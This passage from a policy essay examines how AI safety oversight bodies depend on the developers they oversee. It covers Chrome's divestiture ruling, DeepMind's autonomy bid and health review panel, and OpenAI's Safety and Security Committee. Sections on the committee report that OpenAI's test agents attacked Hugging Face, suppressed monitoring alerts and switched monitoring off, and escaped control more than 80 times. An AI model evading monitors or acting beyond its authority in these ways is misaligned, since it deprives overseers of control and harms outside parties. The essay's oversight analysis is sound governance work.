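If OpenAI sold 60% of the voting shares in a young robotics company but provided most of its funding through loans and kept the right to set its research plans, OpenAI would probably still have to consolidate the company in its financial statements. To avoid that, it would have to give up either its control over the research plans or most of its financial exposure. A parent that wants an Alphabet-style group will be reluctant to do either, because it wants to keep owning the ventures in case one of them succeeds.

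These rules measure control and financial dependence, which can differ greatly from technical dependence. If a start-up built its whole product on OpenAI's models and paid the ordinary price for them, the product would stop working as soon as OpenAI withdrew access, but OpenAI would have no reason to consolidate the start-up. OpenAI would have to consolidate a furniture factory that it bought outright, even though the factory doesn't need language models to operate.

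Similarly, the imaginary developer Larkfield might not have to consolidate its nonprofit safety evaluator in its accounts, even though the evaluator could not work without Larkfield's models. A regulator should therefore not treat a unit's absence from the developer's accounts as evidence that the unit can do its job without the developer.

### Google's Chrome browser

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, mainly through contracts that made its search engine the default on other companies' phones and browsers. The federal government and a group of states then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, along with Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome and several other browsers run. They also asked him to bar Google from releasing another browser without his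 approval. He refused in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

The government had a serious case for making Google sell Chrome. Searches through Chrome's default setting made up 20% of all searches in the United States, and Mehta had himself found that this default significantly narrowed the channels open to rivals. A new owner could offer the default to another search engine. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would shift 7% of the market from Google to its competitors. Wccftech's *A Judge Decides It's An "Overreach" To Require Google To Divest Chrome* names Yahoo, OpenAI and Perplexity as potential buyers. Chrome relied on Google, but the government argued that a new owner could rebuild what the browser needed or get it from Google.

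Mehta took his test mainly from an appeals court's 2001 ruling in the government's case against Microsoft. Under that ruling, courts should break up companies only with great caution, and only after the plaintiffs show a clear and significant causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. The remedy must also fit the wrong. Mehta found that lawful causes, such as the quality of Google's search results, had played an important part in its dominance. His earlier concern had been Google's control of the default setting, which is much narrower than ownership of the browser. The case covered only the United States market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users lived elsewhere. The plaintiffs also had not shown that milder remedies would fail without a sale.

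None of those reasons concerns whether Chrome could operate alone. The government would probably have lost even if Chrome had been a self-contained business, so the ruling is weaker evidence about separability than it might appear.

But Mehta also noted that Chrome relies on Google for finance, marketing and human resources, and on Google's engineers and technical systems for account sign-in, worldwide data storage and cybersecurity. It also uses Google's private APIs, interfaces that let one program use another's services, for translation, price tracking, automatic updates and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. Without these services, he wrote, Chrome would be "a shell of the product that it is today". He doubted that anyone could recreate them or make them available to a buyer, and was highly sceptical that a sale could avoid substantial damage to Chrome.

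For these findings he cited Parisa Tabriz, the Google executive in charge of Chrome, and Jason Nieh, a computer scientist who testified for Google. Both were well placed to describe the systems, but an owner that opposes a sale has a strong incentive to emphasise what the business needs from it, and Google had built those connections itself. Some items on the list would also be much harder to replace than others, since any buyer can hire accountants but very few companies can run systems that serve billions of people.

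Safe Browsing is the item on the list that most resembles a safety function. Mehta named it only once in his discussion of the sale, as an example of a private API, and did not examine what would happen to it under a new owner. Google has long supplied a version of the service to rival browsers, including Firefox, so a buyer could plausibly have obtained that version by contract. The most important question for Chrome's users is whether it would have protected them as well as the internal version.

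The burden of proof also affected the result, because the plaintiffs had to justify a sale and uncertainty about what would happen to Chrome therefore weighed against one. A regulator that wanted to move a safety team out of an AI developer could put the burden on the developer instead, and uncertainty about what would happen to the team would then favour the move. The regulator might also accept more damage than Mehta would. Losing translation and price tracking makes a browser worse for its customers, but an evaluation team that loses comparable conveniences may still be able to find out whether a model is dangerous.

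The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data and to supply them with search results and advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, instead of ordering a sale. It also created a technical committee to help enforce the judgment. The competitors will therefore stay separate from Google while receiving certain inputs from it under a court order. At a hearing in October 2026, nearly a year after his final orders, Judge Mehta expressed concern that preparations were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Although a search engine can survive a year's wait for data, a similar delay would keep a safety unit from testing a model before its release.

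No appeals court has yet ruled on the case. The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google is challenging both the monopoly finding and the order to share data (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The enforcers want the court to uphold the finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*).

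### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. One proposal was to use the kind of structure that nonprofit groups use. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

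Google objected on financial grounds, telling DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense after Google had invested so much, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, published by the technology site The Verge. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google was covering its losses. DeepMind's research had helped extend the battery life of Android phones and cut energy costs in Google's data centres, but the financial benefits were unclear.

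An owner in Google's position could reasonably object to continuing to fund a laboratory it no longer controlled. Autonomy also might not have made DeepMind's work safer, since a laboratory that answers to nobody else must rely on its own leaders' judgement. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the laboratory had explored different structures over the years and had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

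DeepMind depended on Google's money, but Google's ownership of the laboratory probably decided the outcome. Other large investors, including Microsoft at OpenAI, were already funding AI research by then. Even if one of them had offered to fund DeepMind, Google did not have to let it go. No court or regulator examined the proposal, and Google could refuse it without showing that DeepMind would fail under another legal form.

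The founders also wanted a say in how Google would use their work. When Google bought the laboratory, it promised to set up an ethics board, though the board's membership and powers were never clear. The Economist reported in 2019 that this board would own any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) that DeepMind created. When the talks ended, however, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's research and its applications. Most of the people judging whether a use of the technology was acceptable would therefore work for the company that would profit from it.

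In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory builds Google's main models, so separating it today would involve many of the difficulties that Mehta described for Chrome. In 2021 DeepMind was still a distinct laboratory with its own leaders, and it could probably have worked under a different legal form if Google had kept funding it. An owner can thus refuse a separation while it is still feasible and then make it much harder by continuing to integrate the unit.

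### DeepMind Health and its review panel

DeepMind's health division moved closer to Google while DeepMind's leaders were seeking more distance from it. DeepMind launched the division in 2016. Its main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's vital signs or blood results were abnormal.

DeepMind Health was unusual in having a panel of outside reviewers to oversee it. *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) presented the panel as a voluntary attempt to match new technology with new oversight. Research Professional News describes it as a response to concerns about how DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital group, were handling patient data. Britain's data protection regulator later found that their arrangement did not fully comply with the law, as Computer Weekly reported.

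The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was strong on paper. Its first report (2017) lists nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who chaired the panel. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments published by the Science Media Centre. He noted that the panel had its own budget and unfettered access, and that no confidentiality agreements bound its members. Many evaluators of AI models lack such terms.

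The panel also saw that the relationship with Google might become a problem. DeepMind promised on its website never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, but Computer Weekly reports that the panel did not find this clear enough. In BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), Huppert says that Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, had offered assurances about its independence from Google and Alphabet.

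Five months after that report, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. According to DOTmed, DeepMind said it needed more resources and expertise to expand the app. The Verge (2018) reported that only the team working on commercial applications would move. DeepMind kept its research projects, including algorithms to predict eye disease and breast cancer. Hospitals were already using Streams, so it depended on Google more to expand than to keep operating.

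The move ended the panel. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British organisation and that its structure was not right for a product intended for international use. That may be a good reason to redesign the panel, perhaps by adding members from other countries, but it is a weaker reason to have none. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had criticised the Royal Free arrangement, told The Verge that DeepMind had promised never to connect Streams with Google and called the move an "atrocious breach of trust". Sam Smith of the privacy group medConfidential pointed out that DeepMind's promise not to give data to Google did not stop Alphabet from giving Google the whole health division.

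DeepMind (2019) said that it had taken time to obtain the full consent of its partners, who could choose whether to continue and kept full control of patient data. The hospitals therefore had a power that the panel lacked, because Streams is useless to a hospital that withholds its patient records, and Google could not replace those records. The panel had money, access and the freedom to speak, but its authority came from DeepMind and covered a division that its owner could move elsewhere. The hospitals could have compensated for the panel's weakness by requiring in their contracts that any owner of Streams keep an independent panel.

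### Impossible, not worthwhile, or refused

Strictly, a unit cannot be separated if its function would fail even with everyone's cooperation, but people often say a company "could not" separate a unit when they mean something weaker. Chrome comes closest to the strict sense among the cases here, although Mehta found a high risk of serious decline and did not call a sale impossible. OpenAI could have set up its robotics and hardware companies and sold shares in them to outsiders, since a consolidated subsidiary can have other shareholders. It evidently decided that this was not worth doing if their losses would stay in its accounts. Google refused to let DeepMind separate, but its refusal is weak evidence that the laboratory needed Google to function.

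These findings call for different responses. If a unit would fail on its own, engineers may be able to build what it needs, or a contract may secure it. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on whose costs and benefits count. OpenAI considered its own finances, which would matter little to someone who wanted to protect robotics staff from pressure to release an unsafe machine. If an owner refuses to separate a unit, the unit needs a law, a regulator or an earlier agreement rather than better engineering. DeepMind's founders probably had the most bargaining power in 2014, before they sold the company.

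An owner may also claim that a separation is impossible when it is merely unwilling. Outsiders can check such a claim with the input test. OpenAI's reported reason would fail, because a robot does not need an accounting entry to work.

Most of these units were not safety-critical in the sense used here. OpenAI's robotics and hardware divisions and Chrome are mainly useful as examples of how to examine dependence, though a product line that included a household robot strong enough to injure someone could be safety-critical. DeepMind as a whole was closer to a core business, since it built advanced AI systems, but an ethics board with power over the use of those systems would have been safety-critical. The health panel was also safety-critical, on a smaller scale, because its job was to watch what a technology company did with hospital software and patient records. It is the only one of these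 units known to have done such work with its own budget and full access, and it closed because its owner reorganised the business it was watching.

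## A safety committee outside the company it oversees

DeepMind Health's review panel closed when DeepMind handed the product the panel reviewed to Google. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected against a reorganisation. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on condition that the committee stayed with the nonprofit and kept certain powers.

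### How the attorneys general got their terms

The attorneys general of Delaware and California acted as supervisors of charities, not of AI. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state.

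OpenAI first wanted the nonprofit to give up control. Under its December 2024 proposal, the PBC would have run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review in October 2024, for which she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from her and Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

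*OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) argued that a nonprofit with power only to choose the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) could not stop those directors from putting profit first, since Delaware law lets a PBC's board do so. Dorff and Whitmer wanted the PBC's charter to give the mission absolute priority, and they wanted an enforcer with the independence and resources to hold OpenAI to it.

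The final terms, in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), gave the mission priority over profit only on safety and security, which covers anything connected with the committee's decisions. Whitmer and three others, including a former OpenAI employee, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Directors might also apply the rule too narrowly. Cutting a week from a model's tests is plainly a safety decision, but they might treat a promise to launch by a certain date as a commercial one, even if that promise is the reason for the cut.

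Directors who consider only the mission may also disagree about what it requires. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future with widely distributed power is safer. They compare AI safeguards to better roads and seat-belt laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. A director who agrees with them could disregard shareholders and still approve a risky model because they believe wide use helps society adapt.

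OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax form. Critics have emphasized this change, but it weakens the committee less than it seems to, because it doesn't alter the test that directors must apply. The memorandum relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one on the tax form, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's mission as including the safe development of the technology. The tax form may still be evidence of how OpenAI's leaders think about their purpose, as the nonprofit scholar writing in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* believes.

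### Authority to stop a release

The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security while it develops and deploys models. It can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. These thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. The company writes that policy, so if the committee lacked this power, managers could answer an objection by showing that they had followed their own rules.

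The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with practice before the restructuring. The memorandum does not specify what happens if the committee does not respond. An approval right would normally require the company to wait for the committee's approval, but a power to halt releases might only let the committee interrupt a launch that would otherwise go ahead. Like Larkfield's nonprofit, the committee has much more power if the company has to wait.

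The answer may be in the contract, or in a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers. OpenAI had not published the resolution when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. The company must give the contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish either document.

The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. He has no express power to veto the change, but he can take a breach of the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. Charity law also gives him power over the nonprofit's directors, and *Not For Private Gain* argues that he could use it if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. A lawsuit takes far longer than a product launch, so its main use is to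 give directors a reason to be careful beforehand.

Control over releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's test environment, and nobody had proposed a release. The committee's oversight covers development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have ordered the company to monitor such tests. It's less clear that the company needed the committee's approval before running them. That depends on which "actions" the contract covers. The question will matter more if developers keep their most capable models in-house for longer.

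### What the committee gets to know

The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as the committee's chair. He has the right to attend the PBC's board and committee meetings and to receive its directors' papers. This right is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill from one release to the next. If managers tell the PBC's board that a model failed a test, they must tell Kolter too.

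But a board mostly sees what managers prepare for it. According to the California Attorney General's November 2026 complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. If so, Kolter could not have learned of it earlier from board papers. The responders who had noticed the suspicious activity had the best early evidence, and they saw no need to stop the evaluation.

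To find such evidence, the committee would need to question staff and search records without waiting for managers to raise a problem. The memorandum lets the nonprofit access the PBC's employees when reasonably needed, but someone must first know what to ask. Even the staff may have incomplete information. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

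The right to attend meetings and receive papers also belongs only to the chair. Committee members who are directors of the PBC get the papers anyway, but Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, is not a PBC director, and the memorandum gives him no such right. Kolter can presumably brief him, but the committee would be safer if every member had the right, since a chair may be ill, busy or wrong about which document matters.

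### Models and borrowed staff

The committee has no models of its own and relies on a support and services agreement between the PBC and the nonprofit to get them. The California Attorney General wrote the agreement's main terms into the memorandum. The nonprofit gets models, research and staff free of charge, and its board makes the final decision on how much it reasonably needs. The PBC cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

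These terms remove several forms of hold-up. The PBC can't raise its price or let the agreement lapse during a dispute, and it can't refuse a new kind of tool merely because it wasn't listed in 2025.

One weakness of the memorandum is that it sets no deadline for delivery and does not require the PBC to hand over what the nonprofit has requested during a dispute. If the committee wanted a version of a model without its refusal training, to see what a determined attacker could do with it, the PBC could spend two weeks questioning the request in good faith before the nonprofit's board ruled. As with Larkfield's nonprofit, the delay would hurt the committee's work only if the company could release the model without waiting.

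The PBC could also invoke an exception for intellectual property, which requires that any access to advanced research preserve the property's value to whichever organisation owns it. This is sensible, because a stolen model could be commercially ruinous and dangerous. But the PBC could also use the exception to argue against letting the committee send an unreleased model to an outside laboratory, which a committee without its own evaluators may want to do.

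Borrowed employees bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they still work for the company they are helping to judge. An engineer who helps the committee delay a model may return the next month to the manager who wanted to launch it. The memorandum does not protect the engineer's pay or career. If the nonprofit had its own evaluators, it could ask engineers to explain how the PBC tested a model and have the evaluators decide whether the tests were good enough.

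### Is the committee entitled to its own staff?

A year after the deal, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on its promises. The card is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. It refers to a letter that its authors sent Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition sent him one that month, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The card treats Not For Private Gain as a separate group.

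The memorandum doesn't require the nonprofit to staff and resource the committee properly, contrary to the card's description. The paragraphs on the committee specify its place in the nonprofit, its authority and the position of its chair. The paragraph on resources requires the PBC to supply the nonprofit, but it doesn't mention the committee or require the nonprofit to pass anything on to it. OpenAI could therefore comply with the memorandum even if the committee had no full-time staff.

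The card cites Not For Private Gain on this point, and may have turned that group's advice into a duty. The group recommended full-time staff and consulting experts because part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own. It listed this as one of five signs the public could use to judge OpenAI's sincerity. In 2026 it still found no public evidence of such staff.

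A lawyer could make a better argument from the directors' general duties. The memorandum requires them to act with care and in support of the mission, and directors who approve powerful models without anyone to examine the evidence for them may be failing to take care. A court might accept this, but Bonta would have to prove that the directors had been careless, which is much harder than it would be to show that they had left a required post empty.

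This omission means the document protects the committee's power to say no much more firmly than its ability to know when it should. That is surprising, given how much work the attorneys general put into the committee's authority. They may have thought a right to demand staff was enough, or been reluctant to tell a charity how to organise itself.

### A rich nonprofit with one main asset

Money should be the easiest resource for the committee to get. When OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit's 26% stake in the public benefit corporation was worth about $130 billion. Fifty specialists at a generous $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or about 0.04% of the stake's value. The nonprofit could raise the cash by selling a few shares or borrowing against them.

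The same wealth gives the nonprofit a reason to be lenient with the company. If halting a model cut the PBC's value by 5%, the nonprofit would lose $6.5 billion on paper, which is 130 times the yearly cost of those specialists. The directors would not lose that money personally, but they might reasonably think of the hospitals or research it could have funded. A charitable motive could therefore make them reluctant to halt a model, as a commercial motive would.

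The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra shares as significant but had not disclosed their number when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. That group worries that the condition rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A tenfold rise over 15 years needs average growth of about 17% a year, which is fast for a large company but doesn't require rushing out any particular model. The incentive would be stronger if the shares were just short of the target near the deadline, because one successful product might then determine whether the nonprofit received a very large sum or nothing. The ordinary stake probably matters more for now, because its value changes with every piece of good or bad news.

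OpenAI presents the arrangement as a benefit because it makes the nonprofit the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. The nonprofit could reduce its dependence on that success by selling some of its shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, but it would then have fewer votes to protect the PBC's directors from other shareholders.

### The same people on both boards

Nine of the 11 members of the nonprofit's board, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. If the PBC refused to supply something the committee asked for, most of the people settling the dispute would be PBC directors.

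OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the overlap. Directors who help to run the business understand it and learn of developments early, while a wholly separate board might be easy to mislead. On a strict reading of the law, directors also have no competing loyalty when they vote on safety, because they may consider only the mission as PBC directors and owe their loyalty to it as nonprofit directors.

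A director may approve a revenue plan that depends on a new model, then have to decide later the same day whether the model is safe, without regard to that plan. Not For Private Gain said that even conscientious directors would find this difficult to do consistently. It warned that if they were loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless". The attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their duties, but this seems unlikely to do much to counter the commercial pressure.

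Some directors may have other ties. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a company that OpenAI lists as a partner. It adds that Adam D'Angelo, another director, owns part of the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The memorandum requires most PBC directors to be independent but lets the PBC's own board decide who qualifies. The people who apply the test of independence therefore have an interest in passing it, though none of this shows that either man has judged a safety question badly.

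Other shareholders have less power over the board. The PBC's shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining votes. Microsoft held roughly 27% just after the restructuring, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, so the other shareholders could not have reached that threshold without Microsoft.

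New investors can weaken this protection. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares and the nonprofit bought none, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. The other shareholders would then need about 86% of the remaining votes to remove a director, which is still very hard to get. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Shareholders could not remove members of the nonprofit's own board, and they have no power to remove Kolter or Christiano, who have no PBC seats.

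### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met a condition that the attorneys general had set, less than two months before the deadline. Delaware had asked that, within a year, at least two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board. California's slightly different wording provides that at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the chair, will serve only there, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a seat. OpenAI recruited a new person instead. The report card is hostile to OpenAI but accepts that this met the minimum.

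Christiano's views make him an unusual choice for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, describing these figures as rough personal beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He expected that AI systems able to do all of AI research could sharply accelerate progress, and he worried that current training methods might lead such systems to seek power and hide the evidence.

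He brings expertise that the committee could not have contracted from the PBC without also getting the PBC's point of view. A member who understands how companies train models can notice a missing experiment in a briefing that a banker would accept. But he is one director, and the committee works part-time. The outcome he fears most could also happen inside a laboratory, well before anyone asks the committee to approve a release.

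Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The memorandum does not require his own committee to publish its decisions or reasons, which makes it difficult to judge the committee that way. The PBC must report each year on its progress toward the mission, but that report could easily leave out how the committee handled a particular model.

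### Two decisions about Astra

Just before Christiano arrived, OpenAI faced the kind of decision the committee exists for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began supplying Astra, with stronger safeguards, to selected customers.

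Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the committee as reviewing each model's safety and security. If so, it reviewed Astra. But company executives gave the explanations at the launch. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to become the top priority, and Pachocki said the company must be willing to slow down when it lacked confidence. Their reported remarks do not show whether the committee voted, set conditions or only received a briefing.

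Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Again an employee explained the decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI has an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

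Someone at OpenAI was evidently willing to give up a release over safety, which counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins there. It is weaker evidence about the committee, which may have refused its approval or may never have had to decide because managers dropped the model first. In the second case, the committee's power could still have mattered, because managers have little reason to submit a model they expect it to reject. They might equally have dropped the model without a committee, perhaps because regulators and reporters were watching closely after the attack on Hugging Face.

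A brief public notice after each decision would settle most of this. It could give the date of the committee's review, its decision on the release and any conditions, without describing any weakness that an attacker could use. In 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general for a less public measure, requiring the committee to document its reasons at the time of each important decision. Those records would let Bonta check whether the committee had considered only the mission.

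### A possible stock market listing

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to American securities regulators in June 2026, but Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had not decided when to list. A listing before 2027 now looks unlikely. OpenAI has not announced any change to the committee to prepare for one. In July, it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, which increased the overlap between them that critics complain about.

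Going public might help outsiders understand the committee. Its power to stop OpenAI from selling its main product is an obvious risk for investors, so the company will probably have to describe the committee's powers in the public version of the documents. It might also have to explain what happens when the committee does not respond, which the memorandum leaves unclear.

A stock market listing could weaken the committee's independence. The nonprofit would see a daily price for its largest asset, and that price would fall within minutes of an announcement that the committee had blocked a model. The memorandum would still forbid directors to consider that loss. The PBC would still need the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or, with some exceptions, to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The nonprofit would have to give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before agreeing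 to change the mission or weaken its right to appoint directors.

### The attorneys general after the Hugging Face attack

Both attorneys general defended the deal when they announced it. California's Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Jennings said that the structure required "primacy for safety and security", and reminded the company that she was prepared to go to court.

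EyesOnOpenAI was not persuaded, and in May 2026 it wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal because of evidence that had emerged in a lawsuit between Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and Altman. Two months later, the attack on Hugging Face gave him a stronger reason to look again. He announced a formal investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and sued in November.

The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, so the nonprofit that should restrain the company is now its co-defendant. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally and do not depend on the promises in the memorandum. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous. His complaint also repeats, word for word, Christiano's warning about a catastrophic loss of control,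 and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

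Bonta, the California Attorney General, gives a very different account of those dealings. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The memorandum already required senior PBC staff to be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations. If his allegations are true, even an official with subpoena powers and a signed agreement has struggled to learn what happened inside the company. Kolter's committee has no subpoena powers and, as far as anyone outside can tell, no staff.

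## The power to appoint and remove directors

OpenAI's committee can halt a particular release. The nonprofit it belongs to can also choose the company's directors, and an outside trust at Anthropic relies on the same power of appointment. Appointing directors takes longer to have any effect than approving or blocking a decision directly, because it works through the people who will make later decisions.

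Suppose Larkfield plans to release a model in ten days, and an outside body learns that the model failed a safety test. If Larkfield needs the body's approval to release the model, the body can refuse. If the body can only appoint and remove directors, it must work out which directors would allow the release, remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to tell managers to stop the release. Unless all of that happens within ten days, the release goes ahead.

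Using an appointment power also does more damage than blocking a model. When a committee blocks one model, the company loses some sales, but everyone keeps their job. Removing directors or a chief executive forces staff, investors and customers to decide whether they still want to deal with the company, so the holder will hesitate to use the power over a single disputed test.

Outside a crisis, however, an appointment power can achieve more than an approval right. Directors choose the chief executive, set budgets and can demand information years before anyone proposes a particular release. A body that appoints directors who understand how companies train models and don't mind being unpopular may never need to use its power to remove them.

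### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. At the time, the board had authority over the whole organisation, so it could dismiss him directly, whereas today it would have to act through another company's directors. In its announcement, copied in the forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, the board named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive with immediate effect and noted that she already led research, product and safety.

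Within days of Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, following a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. No court had overturned the dismissal. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked most of the staff and investor support it needed to run OpenAI without him.

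Above all, the board lacked the staff's loyalty. Employees held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and a collapse could have made that equity worthless. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on a later interview with Toner, reports her saying that employees heard of only two possible outcomes: Altman would return with complete control and a new board, or OpenAI would be destroyed. Anyone who believed that had good reason to back Altman, whatever they thought of him. The staff's threat is therefore weak evidence that they had examined the board's complaint and rejected it.

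Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and data centre supplier, could put pressure on the board without withdrawing money or computing power, because its job offer gave the staff somewhere to continue their work. If they had accepted, the nonprofit would have kept full control of a company with almost no staff. A merger with Anthropic might have brought in other leaders and researchers, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a proposal for one that month, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

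The board had lacked information for much longer. Toner said in 2024 that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In a longer extract in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, she alleges that Altman withheld information, sometimes lied to the board, and did not tell it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. If she is right about ChatGPT, a power to object to releases would not have helped, but a rule that the company must wait for approval would have forced someone to tell the directors.

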